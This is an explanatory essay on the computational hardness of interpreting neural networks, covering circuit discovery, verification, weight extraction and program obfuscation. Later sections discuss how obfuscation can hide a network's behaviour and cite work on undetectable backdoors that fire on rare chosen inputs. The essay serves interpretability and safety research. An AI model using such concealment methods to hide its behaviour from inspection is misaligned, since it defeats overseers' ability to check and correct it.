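# Are trained neural networks easier to understand than arbitrary programs? Computational hardness, learnability and compressibility

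## What it would mean for trained networks to be special

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple arithmetic steps, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed constants, adds the results and one more constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The constants are the network's weights. Together the neurons form what computer scientists call a circuit, a series of explicit steps that turns input numbers into an output. In a trained network, the weights are set by gradient descent rather than by hand. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all of them slightly to reduce the error on a body of data.

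Developers can therefore inspect every step of a model and still have no idea why it behaves as it does. The field of mechanistic interpretability works on this problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats a network as a learned algorithm whose parts carry out different steps, and the field's job as finding out what each part does. One objection to this project comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time problems take to solve. Some programs seem to be hard to understand however skilled the reader is. If "arbitrary program" means any circuit or network of a given size, including one an adversary built to be hard to read, there are strong reasons to doubt that a fast general method for understanding arbitrary programs exists. For such a method to exist for trained networks, they would have to be special in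 some way.

### A network that is easy to read and hard to question

Suppose a network takes two whole numbers, x and y, each from 2 to 99, and outputs 1 if x times y is 8,633 and 0 otherwise.

Such a network is easy to build. Neurons add, but an identity turns a product into a difference of squares:

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses this identity to get multiplication out of networks that can approximate squaring. Four neurons with a smooth activation function are enough to multiply two inputs to any accuracy, by a construction in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016). Call the product p. Three ReLU neurons then single out the target:

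ReLU(p − 8,632) − 2 · ReLU(p − 8,633) + ReLU(p − 8,634)

For whole numbers p, this equals 1 when p is 8,633 and 0 otherwise. It is a shifted version of the three-neuron "hat" function in *Classification of Data Generated by Gaussian Mixture Models Using Deep ReLU Networks* (2023). The whole task takes only seven neurons, and a patient reader could work out by hand what each one contributes.

The weights show that the input that makes the output 1 is a pair of factors of 8,633, so finding it means factoring 8,633. By hand, that takes at most 24 divisions, one for each prime up to 89, and the last one gives 89 × 97. The work grows quickly with the size of the target. Trial division may have to run up to the square root, which is about 93 for 8,633 and about 10³⁰⁰ for a 600-digit number. Better methods exist, but no known method for ordinary computers is nearly fast enough at that size. In September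 2026, Eric Lu factored a 260-digit challenge number using about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, and Stephen Weis factored a 270-digit one later that month.

The network, meanwhile, barely grows, because the ReLU networks for multiplication in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* increase in size only with the logarithm of the accuracy, so roughly with the number of digits in the target. A reader of the 600-digit version would know exactly what it computes but would have no practical way to find an input that it accepts.

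An algorithm is fast, or runs in polynomial time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *Theory and AI Alignment*, deciding whether any input makes an arbitrary neural network output 1 is provably NP-hard. A fast algorithm for this problem could also be used to factor large numbers quickly. Suppose a network outputs 1 exactly when its input x is a factor of a given 600-digit number, other than 1 and the number itself. One could add a check that x lies below some bound, ask whether any input still makes the network output 1, and keep halving the range. About a thousand questions would find the smallest such factor. Factoring is probably not NP-hard,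 and nobody has proved that a fast method for it is impossible.

NP-hard problems are hard in the worst case, which means that no fast algorithm solves every instance, assuming the standard conjecture that finding a solution is sometimes much harder than checking one. Average-case hardness is a stronger property. It means that no fast algorithm solves even most of the instances drawn from a stated distribution. The choice of distribution matters a lot. In factoring, for example, half of all whole numbers are even, so finding a factor of them is trivial. Even 8,633 is easier to factor than it looks, since 93² − 8,633 = 4², which makes the factors 93 − 4 and 93 + 4. This method is fast when the two factors are very close together, so cryptographers use products of large random primes that are not close together.

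Training also defines a distribution over networks, because the network it produces depends on the architecture, the data and the random starting weights. A worst-case theorem about networks in general doesn't settle whether the networks that training tends to produce are hard to understand, and the case for interpretability depends on their being easier than the worst case.

### What the weights add to the outputs

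Someone with black-box access to a network can only run it on chosen inputs. Customers are usually in this position. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) describes companies deploying models as remote services, where users submit inputs and get back an output or a label. Someone with white-box access can also read the weights. The difference is large on the seven-neuron network, where only two of the 9,604 possible pairs give a 1. A black-box tester who tries a thousand random pairs will see only zeros about four times in five. Someone who reads the weights sees the number 8,633 and needs at most 24 divisions to find the two pairs.

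Aaronson asks, in general terms, which facts about a deep network a polynomial-time algorithm could find by reading the weights but not by only running the network. The time limit matters because a tester with unlimited time could run every possible input and observe the network's complete behaviour, so the weights would add nothing about that behaviour. The comparison with black-box access keeps us from crediting an interpretability method with facts that a few test runs would have revealed.

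That worry about credit is practical. *Pando* (2026) tests interpretability methods on models with planted decision rules, and includes a theorem that bounds how much accuracy any white-box tool can add to what an evaluator learns from test runs and the model's own verbal explanation. If prompting alone brings out a sufficient description of the rule, black-box access can match any white-box method. The theorem allows any predictor, however long it takes to compute, so it measures the information the weights add. But Aaronson's question is partly about time, because weights that add no information in principle may still save an astronomically long search.

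Someone with only black-box access can learn a surprising amount about some networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) recovered weights from outputs alone, by attacking the network as a cryptanalyst attacks a cipher with a secret key. Most such attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture, but *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* credits Daniely and Granot with a 2023 method that doesn't require this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their method yields a network that gives the same output as the original on every input. Where such an attack works, white-box access adds little to what queries can provide.

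Pseudorandom functions are the opposite extreme. A short secret key determines such a function, but no fast algorithm without the key can tell it from a random one. Even after seeing the outputs on as many chosen inputs as time allows, the algorithm cannot predict the output on a new input. If a network computed such a function, white-box access would reveal the key if it were stored openly in the weights, but might help very little if someone had hidden the key well.

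### Function, encoding and history

Trained networks could differ from arbitrary programs in the functions they compute. Training fits a network to examples, so it should mostly reach functions that examples can teach. The standard formal version of this idea is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable if a fast algorithm, given random labelled examples of any function in the class, can with high probability find a function that matches the original on nearly all inputs from the same source.

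Networks can express many functions that are not learnable in this sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a theorem about intersections of halfspaces, where a halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If certain problems about short vectors in lattices are as hard as cryptographers assume, then no fast learner can predict intersections of n^ε halfspaces in n dimensions, for any constant ε above zero. This holds even if the learner may output any program, yet two-layer networks of threshold units can easily compute these functions. The hard data in the theorem look nothing like natural images or language, so the result is no obstacle to ordinary training. But it suggests that training can learn only a small part of the functions that networks can compute.

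It is less clear whether that restriction helps a reader. Random examples for the 600-digit factoring network would practically never include an accepted pair, so gradient descent would train only on examples labelled 0. It could settle on a network that always outputs 0, which is as easy to learn as any function. But the factoring network agrees with this constant network on almost every input, so a guarantee of approximate correctness allows either. We can infer a lot about a network's typical behaviour from learnability, but little about its behaviour on rare inputs, which are often what people worry about.

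A related idea is that trained networks compute functions with short descriptions. An object's description length is the number of bits in a description that suffices to reproduce it, and a network with a billion weights may compute a function that can be described in far fewer bits. Sharkey and colleagues count theories of this "simplicity bias" among several accounts of why networks generalise that have not yet led to usable methods of interpretation. Questions about a function can also be hard to answer even when its description is short. The factoring network, including its target, can be described in one line, and a pseudorandom function can be described by a short program and its key.

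The second possible difference is in the encoding, the way the weights represent the function the network computes. Another small network could output 1 only when x and y are 89 and 97, in either order. It would behave exactly like the first network on every input, so no black-box test could distinguish them. But its weights would contain the accepting pair, whereas the first network's weights contain only the product. Converting the new network into the first takes one multiplication, while the reverse requires factoring. Multiplication of large random primes is the classic candidate for a one-way function, which is fast to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs.

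Someone who wants to hide what a program does can exploit such gaps deliberately. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but its text is hard to learn from. Aaronson expects that in the worst case it could conceal some facts about a network's behaviour. How well it conceals a program always depends on the purpose. Saxena and Wyseur (2008), in *On White-Box Cryptography and Obfuscation*, distinguish "useful" from "useless" information that a program's text reveals beyond its black-box behaviour. They prove that if a family of functions is not approximately learnable, no obfuscation of those functions can meet every security goal, though the goal it fails may be contrived. The condition on learnability matters because if an outsider can reconstruct a function from queries, obfuscation has nothing to hide.

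The main intuition for thinking that trained encodings are benign is that gradient descent isn't designed to hide anything. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It concludes that networks "are not arbitrary black boxes", based mainly on two well-studied mechanisms in language models: induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, and a circuit that identifies which person in a sentence is the indirect object. But these are narrow behaviours, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes research in the field as limited to toy models or small fragments of larger ones. An encoding can also be hard to read even if nobody tried to hide anything. The first factoring network has nothing deliberately hidden in it, but inspecting it still doesn't reveal its accepting pair.

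Finally, a trained network has a history: the data, the random starting weights, the order of the examples and all the intermediate versions. Someone who built the factoring network by multiplying 89 and 97 can answer the hard question at once from their notes, but not from the finished weights. Aaronson relays a question from Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, about how much access to the whole training process would help with interpretation, and whether a short "digest" of it would help as much. If the history helps enough, trained networks could be special even when their function and encoding are as awkward as those of an arbitrary program, and it would make sense to build an explanation during training. An outsider with only the final weights would not benefit.

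### What counts as understanding

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it more precisely. The definition does not specify who or what makes the predictions.

Most interpretability research aims to give people an account, usually partial, of what the parts of a network do, in words or diagrams. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets a different goal, which it calls "full, algorithmic understanding". Here the explanation is a formal object that an algorithm uses to estimate properties of the network's outputs, and it may be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* presents the same programme as an attempt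 to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, using mathematical explanations instead of natural-language ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* includes a similar open problem, which is to find informal arguments about AI systems that a machine can check, whether or not a human can follow them.

An interpretability query is narrower than either. It is a precisely stated question about a network's behaviour or internals, such as "which input gives a 1?", and success means answering it.

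Meeting one of these goals does not guarantee meeting the others. A person can understand the 600-digit version of the factoring network completely. An algorithm that knows the target is a product of two different primes, both within the input range, can also calculate the network's average output exactly, as two divided by the number of possible pairs, without finding the primes. But the query about the accepting input remains infeasible to answer. Conversely, in a huge network that nobody understands, it may be trivial to establish that one input never affects the output, because every weight attached to it is zero.

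Hardness theorems need an exactly stated problem, so they apply most directly to queries. They apply less directly to human understanding, because a person studying one network doesn't need a procedure that works on all of them. Still, much of the field's practical work consists of queries or something close to them. The most common is to find a small part of a network, or "circuit", that suffices for a given behaviour. Several versions of that search are intractable for arbitrary networks.

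## Finding circuits in arbitrary networks

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard about a dozen versions of this search are. They studied multilayer perceptrons, simple neural networks in which each layer of neurons feeds only the next. Their networks use ReLU neurons and a final step that turns the last sum into a 0 or a 1. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results are also relevant to searches for individual neurons inside a language model.

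### What a circuit query asks for

A circuit here is any subset of a network's neurons together with the connections among them. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network when all other neurons are set to zero. A set of neurons is necessary if every sufficient circuit contains at least one neuron from it.

Other queries leave the rest of the network running. In ablation, the goal is to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output. In clamping, the goal is to find a small set that changes the output when held at a fixed value. In patching, a researcher runs the network on one input, records each neuron's value, and copies some of these values into runs on other inputs. The goal is to find a small set of neurons whose copied values restore the first input's output in all of those runs.

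Each query has a local version, about one input or a short list of inputs, and a global version, about every possible input. Queries also differ in how they restrict the circuit's size. A minimum circuit is the smallest one in the network. A minimal circuit is one that contains no smaller circuit that would also qualify, so a network can have minimal circuits of very different sizes. In a bounded query, the circuit can have at most a given number of neurons.

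### A graph wired into the weights

To prove that a query is NP-hard, researchers show how to translate a known NP-hard problem into it. For sufficient circuits, Adolfi and colleagues start from the clique problem. The task in that problem is to decide, given a list of people and a record of who knows whom, whether there is a group of k people who all know one another.

Take five people and k = 3. Ann knows Ben, Ann knows Cat, Ben knows Cat, Cat knows Dan, and Dan knows Eve. The network for this puzzle has twelve neurons in four layers:

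- One input neuron passes its value on to every neuron in the next layer.
- Five person neurons, one for each person, copy the value they receive.
- Five pair neurons, one for each acquaintance, add the values of their two people and subtract 1. A pair neuron is therefore active only if both of its people are.
- One output neuron adds up the pair neurons and subtracts 2. The final step turns a positive result into 1 and anything else into 0, so the output is 1 only if at least three pair neurons are active.

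On input 1, all five pair neurons are active and the network outputs 1. A sufficient circuit of at most eight neurons needs the input neuron, the output neuron and three active pair neurons, which leaves room for three neurons for people. Three people form three pairs only if they all know one another, so the circuit must contain Ann, Ben, Cat and the three pairs among them. The pairs Ben–Cat, Cat–Dan and Dan–Eve would also make the network output 1, but they involve four people, so that circuit would have nine neurons.

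The same construction works for any graph and any k. A group of k vertices has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the output neuron subtracts k(k − 1)/2 − 1, and the size limit is k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2. A circuit within the limit exists exactly when the graph contains a clique of size k. The network can be written down quickly, so a fast algorithm for finding small sufficient circuits would also solve the clique problem quickly.

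The hard instances are therefore built by hand. Every connection has weight 0 or 1, and the pattern of ones is a copy of the graph. The network computes a trivial function that copies its input, 0 or 1, to its output. Adolfi and colleagues use the same network to prove that the global query is also NP-hard.

Two examples are enough to teach someone this function, and its description is about as short as possible. Yet finding a smallest circuit for it is NP-hard when the input can be any network that computes it. So no restriction on the function alone, such as requiring it to be learnable or compressible, can make this query easy in the worst case. If the query is easy for trained networks, the reason must be how training encodes the function or information in the training history.

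### Which queries are hard

The table gives the main results. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and its proposed solutions are quick to check. The class coNP contains problems where a "no" answer is quick to check, and #P contains problems of counting solutions that are quick to check.

| Query | One input | Every input | Shallow network, small circuit | Close approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
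| Sufficient circuit, bounded size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | still hard | ruled out |
| Minimal sufficient circuit, bounded size | NP-complete | NP-hard | still hard | open |
| Minimal sufficient circuit, any size | open | open | open | not applicable |
| Counting bounded sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard | still hard | not applicable |
| Necessary circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard | still hard | ruled out |
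| Ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard | still hard | ruled out |
| Clamping | NP-complete | NP-hard | still hard | ruled out |
| Patching | NP-complete | NP-hard | still hard | ruled out |
| Robustness to removing neurons | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | still hard | open |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | fast | open | fast for one input | not needed |
| Quasi-minimal patching | fast | open | fast for one input | not needed |
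| Neurons that respond to a concept | fast | open | fast for one input | not needed |

The global sufficient-circuit query is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is probably harder than any problem in NP. Checking a circuit on one input only requires running it, but checking it on every input requires searching for an input where it disagrees with the full network, and that search is itself hard. Any NP-complete query translates efficiently into satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, and good SAT solvers can often handle large formulas. Under standard conjectures, the global sufficient-circuit query has no such efficient translation.

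Some hard problems become tractable when a particular quantity is small. Complexity theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if its running time may grow arbitrarily fast in that quantity but grows only polynomially in everything else. Small depth and circuit size don't make the circuit query tractable. The clique network always has four layers, one input, one output and weights no larger than 1, and its constants and circuit size depend only on k. Since the clique problem is fixed-parameter intractable in k, the circuit query is intractable even when all these quantities are small. Limiting the total number of neurons does help, because one can then try every subset, but 300 neurons already have about 10⁹⁰ subsets.

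Finding a circuit close to the smallest size is also hard. For sufficient circuits, no fast algorithm can get as close to the minimum size as we like, unless finding solutions is no harder than checking them. A fast algorithm might still always come within some fixed factor of the minimum, such as ten. For necessary circuits, Adolfi and colleagues rule this out too, whatever the factor.

### Weaker questions with fast answers

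Some circuit queries have fast algorithms even though the number of candidate circuits is exponential. The most useful of these queries is for what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. Every neuron in a minimal circuit is a breaking point, which means the circuit fails without it. In a quasi-minimal circuit, only one known neuron is guaranteed to be a breaking point, and the others may be superfluous.

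The algorithm puts the neurons in some order and considers removing them one after another. The network works with no neurons removed and fails with all of them removed. The algorithm tests the network halfway through this sequence, keeps the half that starts with a working network and ends with a failing one, and repeats until only two neighbouring networks remain. The neuron that differs between them is the breaking point. This takes roughly n log n steps for n neurons.

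How much the result explains depends on the order in which neurons are removed. In the acquaintance network, if the algorithm first removes Dan–Eve, Cat–Dan, Eve and Dan, it returns the eight-neuron circuit for Ann, Ben and Cat. If it removes Cat first, only two pair neurons remain active and the output changes immediately, so it returns all twelve neurons with Cat marked as the breaking point. That result meets the definition but explains almost nothing about the network. In practice, researchers can use gradients or other clues to choose a better order, but this does not strengthen the guarantee.

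Adolfi and colleagues think this is roughly what existing tools find. Their example is the automated method of Conmy and colleagues (2023), which removes components one at a time when doing so has a small enough effect on behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard queries, but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why the method sometimes gives interesting results, and why its circuits can contain unneeded parts and fail on new inputs.

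Two further queries are manageable. One can find neurons that respond strongly to every example of a concept and weakly to every counterexample by running the network on these inputs and reading off the neurons' values. One can also test whether a behaviour survives no matter which few neurons are removed from a chosen set, as long as the set is small. Guaranteeing this for all inputs also requires the number of input neurons to be small.

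### Simpler models and simpler explanations

This line of work began with questions about inputs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of model that answer yes or no from a list of binary features: perceptrons, free binary decision diagrams and multilayer perceptrons. A perceptron is a single weighted sum with a threshold. A free binary decision diagram is a flowchart of questions about the features, in which no path asks the same question twice.

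They asked how few features one must flip to change a decision, and how few are enough to guarantee the decision whatever values the others take (a "sufficient reason"). They also asked how many ways of filling in missing features lead to a yes.

| Model | Fewest changes | Smallest sufficient reason | Counting completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | fast | fast | #P-complete |
| Decision diagram | fast | NP-complete | fast |
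| Multilayer perceptron | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | #P-complete |

In a perceptron, each feature contributes separately to the sum, so one can find the smallest sufficient reason by sorting the features by how much they matter and taking the top ones. Counting completions is much harder, since it amounts to counting the ways to pack a bag without exceeding a weight limit. In a decision diagram, one can count completions by working backwards through the flowchart, but the smallest sufficient reason is hard to find. So neither simple model is easier to interpret on every query. All three queries are hard for multilayer perceptrons, and Adolfi and colleagues later showed that the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard to find even with a single hidden layer.

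A network can keep some of the perceptron's advantage if its designers restrict its architecture. Neural additive models use a separate small network for each feature and add up the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies these models, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers the wider family. Suppose such a model outputs yes when the sum exceeds a threshold. To find a smallest sufficient reason for a yes, one can compute how far each feature's contribution could fall if its value changed, then fix features in order, largest possible fall first, until the answer can't change. If each feature's network has one hidden layer, the falls are also easy to compute, because a function of one variable made from m ReLU neurons has at most m bends. This advantage comes from the architecture, so it holds for every setting of the weights, trained or not.

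### Certifying behaviour on every input

Safety researchers often need a guarantee about a network's outputs more than they need a circuit. Verification means proving that a network obeys some rule on every input in a range. This is hard because ReLU neurons can compute logical operations. For inputs of 0 and 1, a neuron with weight −1 and constant 1 computes NOT, and one with n weights of 1 and constant −(n − 1) computes AND. Networks of these neurons can compute any logical formula, and proving that such a network never outputs 1 means proving that its formula has no solution. In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who built the Reluplex verification solver, proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks and linear rules.

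Restricting the number of inputs is not enough to make verification fast in general. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that deciding whether a ReLU network ever gives a positive output is fixed-parameter intractable in the number of inputs, even for networks with one hidden layer and no added constants. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger version of the usual conjecture, the running time must grow like the problem size raised to a power roughly proportional to the number of inputs. This is manageable for two or three inputs but impractical for thousands.

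*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), a preprint, builds a broader argument on results like these. It claims that no procedure for certifying AI systems as aligned can be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it certifies every aligned one) and fast all at once. Any two of these properties are possible together. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time, methods that compute cautious bounds are sound and fast but miss some safe systems, and a procedure that always answers "aligned" is complete and fast but not sound.

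Agarwal gives two reasons for the trilemma. First, verification is NP-complete, which rules out a fast procedure that is both sound and complete. Second, a fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs, and some misaligned system will agree with an aligned one on all of them. Agarwal's example is a model whose only weight is a number θ, and which outputs 1 when its input, between 0 and 1, exceeds θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Models with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries no input in that range cannot tell them apart.

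The second argument assumes a verifier that learns about the system only from its outputs, but someone with white-box access can read θ. The argument therefore shows a limit of black-box testing and doesn't apply to interpretability. Only the first argument applies to a verifier that reads the weights. Assuming the usual conjecture, it rules out having all three properties for arbitrary ReLU networks, but it adds nothing to the 2017 worst-case theorem.

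The preprint also tests a trained network with two inputs, 32 hidden neurons and one output. Agarwal trained it to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, then tried to certify this with interval bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer to compute a guaranteed lower bound on the output. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region, but failed on boxes covering 64% or more. On the full region, the bound was only 0.0002. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma.

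It is weak evidence for that. Each hidden neuron switches on or off across a straight line in the input plane, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces. The output is linear within each piece, so its lowest value there lies at a corner. Checking every corner would quickly give an exact answer. This network is therefore easy to verify, and the gap at 64% comes from a crude method. The network also reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, so the rule may be false somewhere in the region, in which case no sound method could certify it.

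### From all networks to trained ones

These theorems cover every possible setting of the weights, but training produces only some of those settings. Restricting a hard problem can make it easy. The clique problem, for example, becomes easy if nobody knows more than ten people, because one only has to search among each person's acquaintances. Other restrictions leave it just as hard. So the theorems don't establish whether finding circuits is hard in trained networks. To prove that it is, someone would have to show that training can produce weights that encode hard puzzles, and to prove that it isn't, they would have to identify a property that training reliably produces and an algorithm that uses it.

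Adolfi and colleagues argue that, under standard conjectures, any fast algorithm for the hard queries must fail on more than a small number of cases. This does not show that the queries are hard for trained networks, because the cases cover all networks of a given size. Trained networks may be a tiny fraction of those, so an algorithm could succeed on every trained network and still fail on many others.

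Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful internal structure, but write that the empirical evidence "speaks against this". They cite experiments in which automated methods disagree about the circuit for a task, or find circuits that stop matching the network outside the test data. They also suggest that such experiments make worst-case analysis a lower bound on real-world difficulty. The experiments don't establish this, because we would expect the same failures whether trained networks were hard instances or the methods were poor and the instances easy. Methods could also disagree because a network has several working circuits. Adolfi and colleagues themselves note that such redundancy makes a circuit easier to find but harder to defend as the explanation.

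Exact verification takes exponential time in the worst case, but Agarwal describes it as practical for moderate-sized networks such as embedded controllers. Real instances can therefore be much easier than the worst case, though a controller is weak evidence about a language model with billions of weights. The theorems also don't rule out a method that succeeds on the networks people care about and gives up on the rest, or a proof about an individual circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks that kind of proof for automated circuit discovery.

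Adolfi and colleagues do not think their results should discourage interpretability research. They recommend looking for quantities that stay small in real networks, designing queries that are easier to answer but still useful, and studying the statistics of learned weights. Those statistics could support an average-case analysis, which would apply to trained networks much more directly. Such an analysis would need a mathematical description of the distribution over networks, and no one has one for the networks that gradient descent produces from a large dataset. Cryptographers do have distributions over programs that they can describe exactly and believe are hard to read on average.

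## Obfuscated programs written as neural networks

Those distributions come from program obfuscation. They apply to neural networks because any Boolean circuit, which computes with bits using AND, OR and NOT gates, can be translated into a network of similar size. As in the proof that verification is hard, AND and NOT each take one ReLU neuron. OR takes two. For bits a and b, the first neuron computes ReLU(1 − a − b), which is 1 only if both bits are 0, and the second is a NOT neuron that reverses the result. A circuit with a million gates becomes a network with at most two million neurons, plus some that copy values forward if each layer may feed only the next. A program with a fixed input length and a time limit can be converted into a circuit with not many more gates than the program has steps, so an obfuscated program can also be written as a list of network weights.

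Translating circuits into networks takes more care when the inputs are real numbers, because a ReLU network's output changes continuously while a number's binary digits can jump. For example, 0.5 is 0.1000 in binary, but a number just below it begins 0.0111. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) prove in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that the translation still works approximately. If a circuit's output changes by at most ε between neighbouring inputs, a network of polynomial size can match it to within 2ε. They also prove the reverse, that a circuit of polynomial size can closely match a network whose output is not too steep. The translation is more direct for language models, because they take text, which is already discrete. Any method of obfuscating circuits can therefore also be used to obfuscate networks.

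### Two definitions of obfuscation

An obfuscated program may run at most polynomially slower than the original. Definitions differ in what a reader of the new program must be unable to learn. The most demanding definition, virtual black-box obfuscation, requires that whatever one fast algorithm can work out from the obfuscated code, another can work out from query access alone. Saxena and Wyseur list three common versions, which differ in whether the algorithm has to produce something indistinguishable from the obfuscated program, the value of a function, or only a yes-or-no answer.

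*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak et al., 2001) proves that no obfuscator achieves even the yes-or-no version for all programs. The proof uses the fact that one program's code can be another program's input. Choose two long random strings, a and b. Let C be a program that outputs b on input a, and zero on every other input. Let D be a program that takes the code of another program, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b. Someone with obfuscated versions of both can run D on the obfuscated code of C and get 1. If C were replaced by a program that always outputs zero, D would output 0, so having the code is enough to tell C from the program that always outputs zero.

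Query access is not enough, because C outputs 0 on every input a tester is likely to try, and D outputs 0 for every program a tester could write without knowing a and b. The attack works against any obfuscator, since it only requires the obfuscated C to compute the same function as C. A single program can combine C and D, using an extra input bit to choose between them. Circuits need a further step, because their input length is fixed and they can't take as input the description of a circuit larger than themselves. Barak and colleagues solved this by having D process the other circuit one gate at a time, on encrypted values.

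So some networks have weights that always reveal something queries do not, however thoroughly someone scrambles them. The fact revealed in this proof is contrived, but the failure also has practical consequences. *On Quantum Obfuscation* (2016) notes that there is no generic way to turn a private-key cipher into a public-key one by obfuscating its encryption program. Virtual black-box obfuscation is still possible for some limited families, including, under suitable assumptions, programs that only check a secret string.

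Barak and colleagues proposed indistinguishability obfuscation as a weaker alternative. It requires that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no fast algorithm can distinguish their obfuscated versions noticeably better than by guessing.

This guarantee is enough to protect the primes in the factoring example. The two factoring networks compute the same function, but one has only the product in its weights and the other has the two prime factors. Suppose the product has 600 digits, and someone pads the networks to the same size and obfuscates both. A fast method of extracting the primes from the network that contains them would either work on the other network too, which would amount to factoring the product, or fail there, which would tell the networks apart. The first is impossible if factoring is infeasible, and the guarantee rules out the second.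 Goldwasser and Rothblum generalised this reasoning in 2007 to show that a program obfuscated this way reveals no more than any other program of the same size that computes the same function.

Such an obfuscator is easy to build if speed doesn't matter. *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017) explains that it can replace every program with a standard form that depends only on the function the program computes, such as a complete table of inputs and outputs. For 100-bit inputs, though, the table would have about 10³⁰ entries. Researchers proposed several faster constructions, and others broke some of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai then gave one in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) that is secure if four assumptions hold, all of kinds that cryptographers had already studied. Two are about solving linear equations with errors, one is about a very simple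 type of pseudorandom generator, and one is about groups built from elliptic curves. Nobody has proved these assumptions, and the construction is far too slow to use in practice.

The two definitions can also conflict. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) prove in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all circuits, then virtual black-box obfuscation fails for every family of pseudorandom functions when the attacker has certain side information, which need not depend on the secret key. The failure Barak and colleagues found can therefore also occur in programs that nobody designed to produce it, although the leaked information need not be the key.

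### Learnable functions and obfuscation

Obfuscation matters less if outsiders can learn the network's function from its inputs and outputs. Suppose a class of functions is exactly learnable from queries, meaning that a fast algorithm can choose inputs, observe the outputs and return a program that agrees with the function on every input. If a network N computes a function in this class, however scrambled N is, a reader can run the algorithm, using N only to answer its queries, and obtain a new program P that computes the same function.

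The learner never looks at the weights of N, so with the same random choices it would return the same P for any other network that computes this function, however scrambled its weights are. Since N and P behave identically, the reader can answer any question about N's behaviour by running the learner and then analysing P. Scrambling can't make the behaviour take longer to work out than those two steps.

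Some functions of 100 bits add up a constant, a weight for each bit that is 1, and a weight for each pair of bits that are both 1. The output on the all-zeros input is the constant. The outputs on the 100 inputs with a single 1 then give the individual weights, and the outputs on the 4,950 inputs with two 1s give the pair weights. If an obfuscated network with a hundred million neurons computes such a function, running it on these 5,051 inputs is enough to reduce it to a list of 5,051 numbers.

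By the same argument, any exactly learnable class has a virtual black-box obfuscator, which publishes P instead of N. Anyone with query access to N could have produced P, so publishing it reveals nothing beyond what queries reveal. It conceals only how N was written. Obfuscation can therefore conceal a network's behaviour only if outsiders cannot learn its function exactly from queries. If training produced only functions from a known, exactly learnable class, nobody could use obfuscation to conceal what a trained network does.

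### What rebuilding leaves out

The reader has to know that the function belongs to the class. Suppose the network with 100 input bits follows the pair-weight formula on every input except one, which has fifty 1s. None of the 5,051 queries has more than two 1s, so the learner returns a program that is wrong on that input. The reader could compare the program with the network on further inputs, but there are about 10³⁰ of them, and checking that two networks agree on every input is as hard as verification in general. Nobody has shown that the networks gradient descent produces from large datasets belong to an exactly learnable class.

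Most positive results about learning guarantee only an approximation, so even when the function belongs to the class, the learner can get rare inputs wrong, as with the factoring network. A program that is right on all but one in a million of the 100-bit inputs is wrong on about 10²⁴ of them, possibly including one that someone chose in advance to trigger bad behaviour.

Rebuilding a function exactly doesn't make every question about it easy either. Even with the full list of 5,051 numbers, finding the input with the largest output is NP-hard in general, because the problem of splitting a network of acquaintances into two groups with as many links as possible between them can be translated into it. This difficulty comes from the function itself, not from obfuscation. Questions about a neural network's parts, rather than its function, can also stay hard, even when the function is as simple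 as the one for the acquaintance network.

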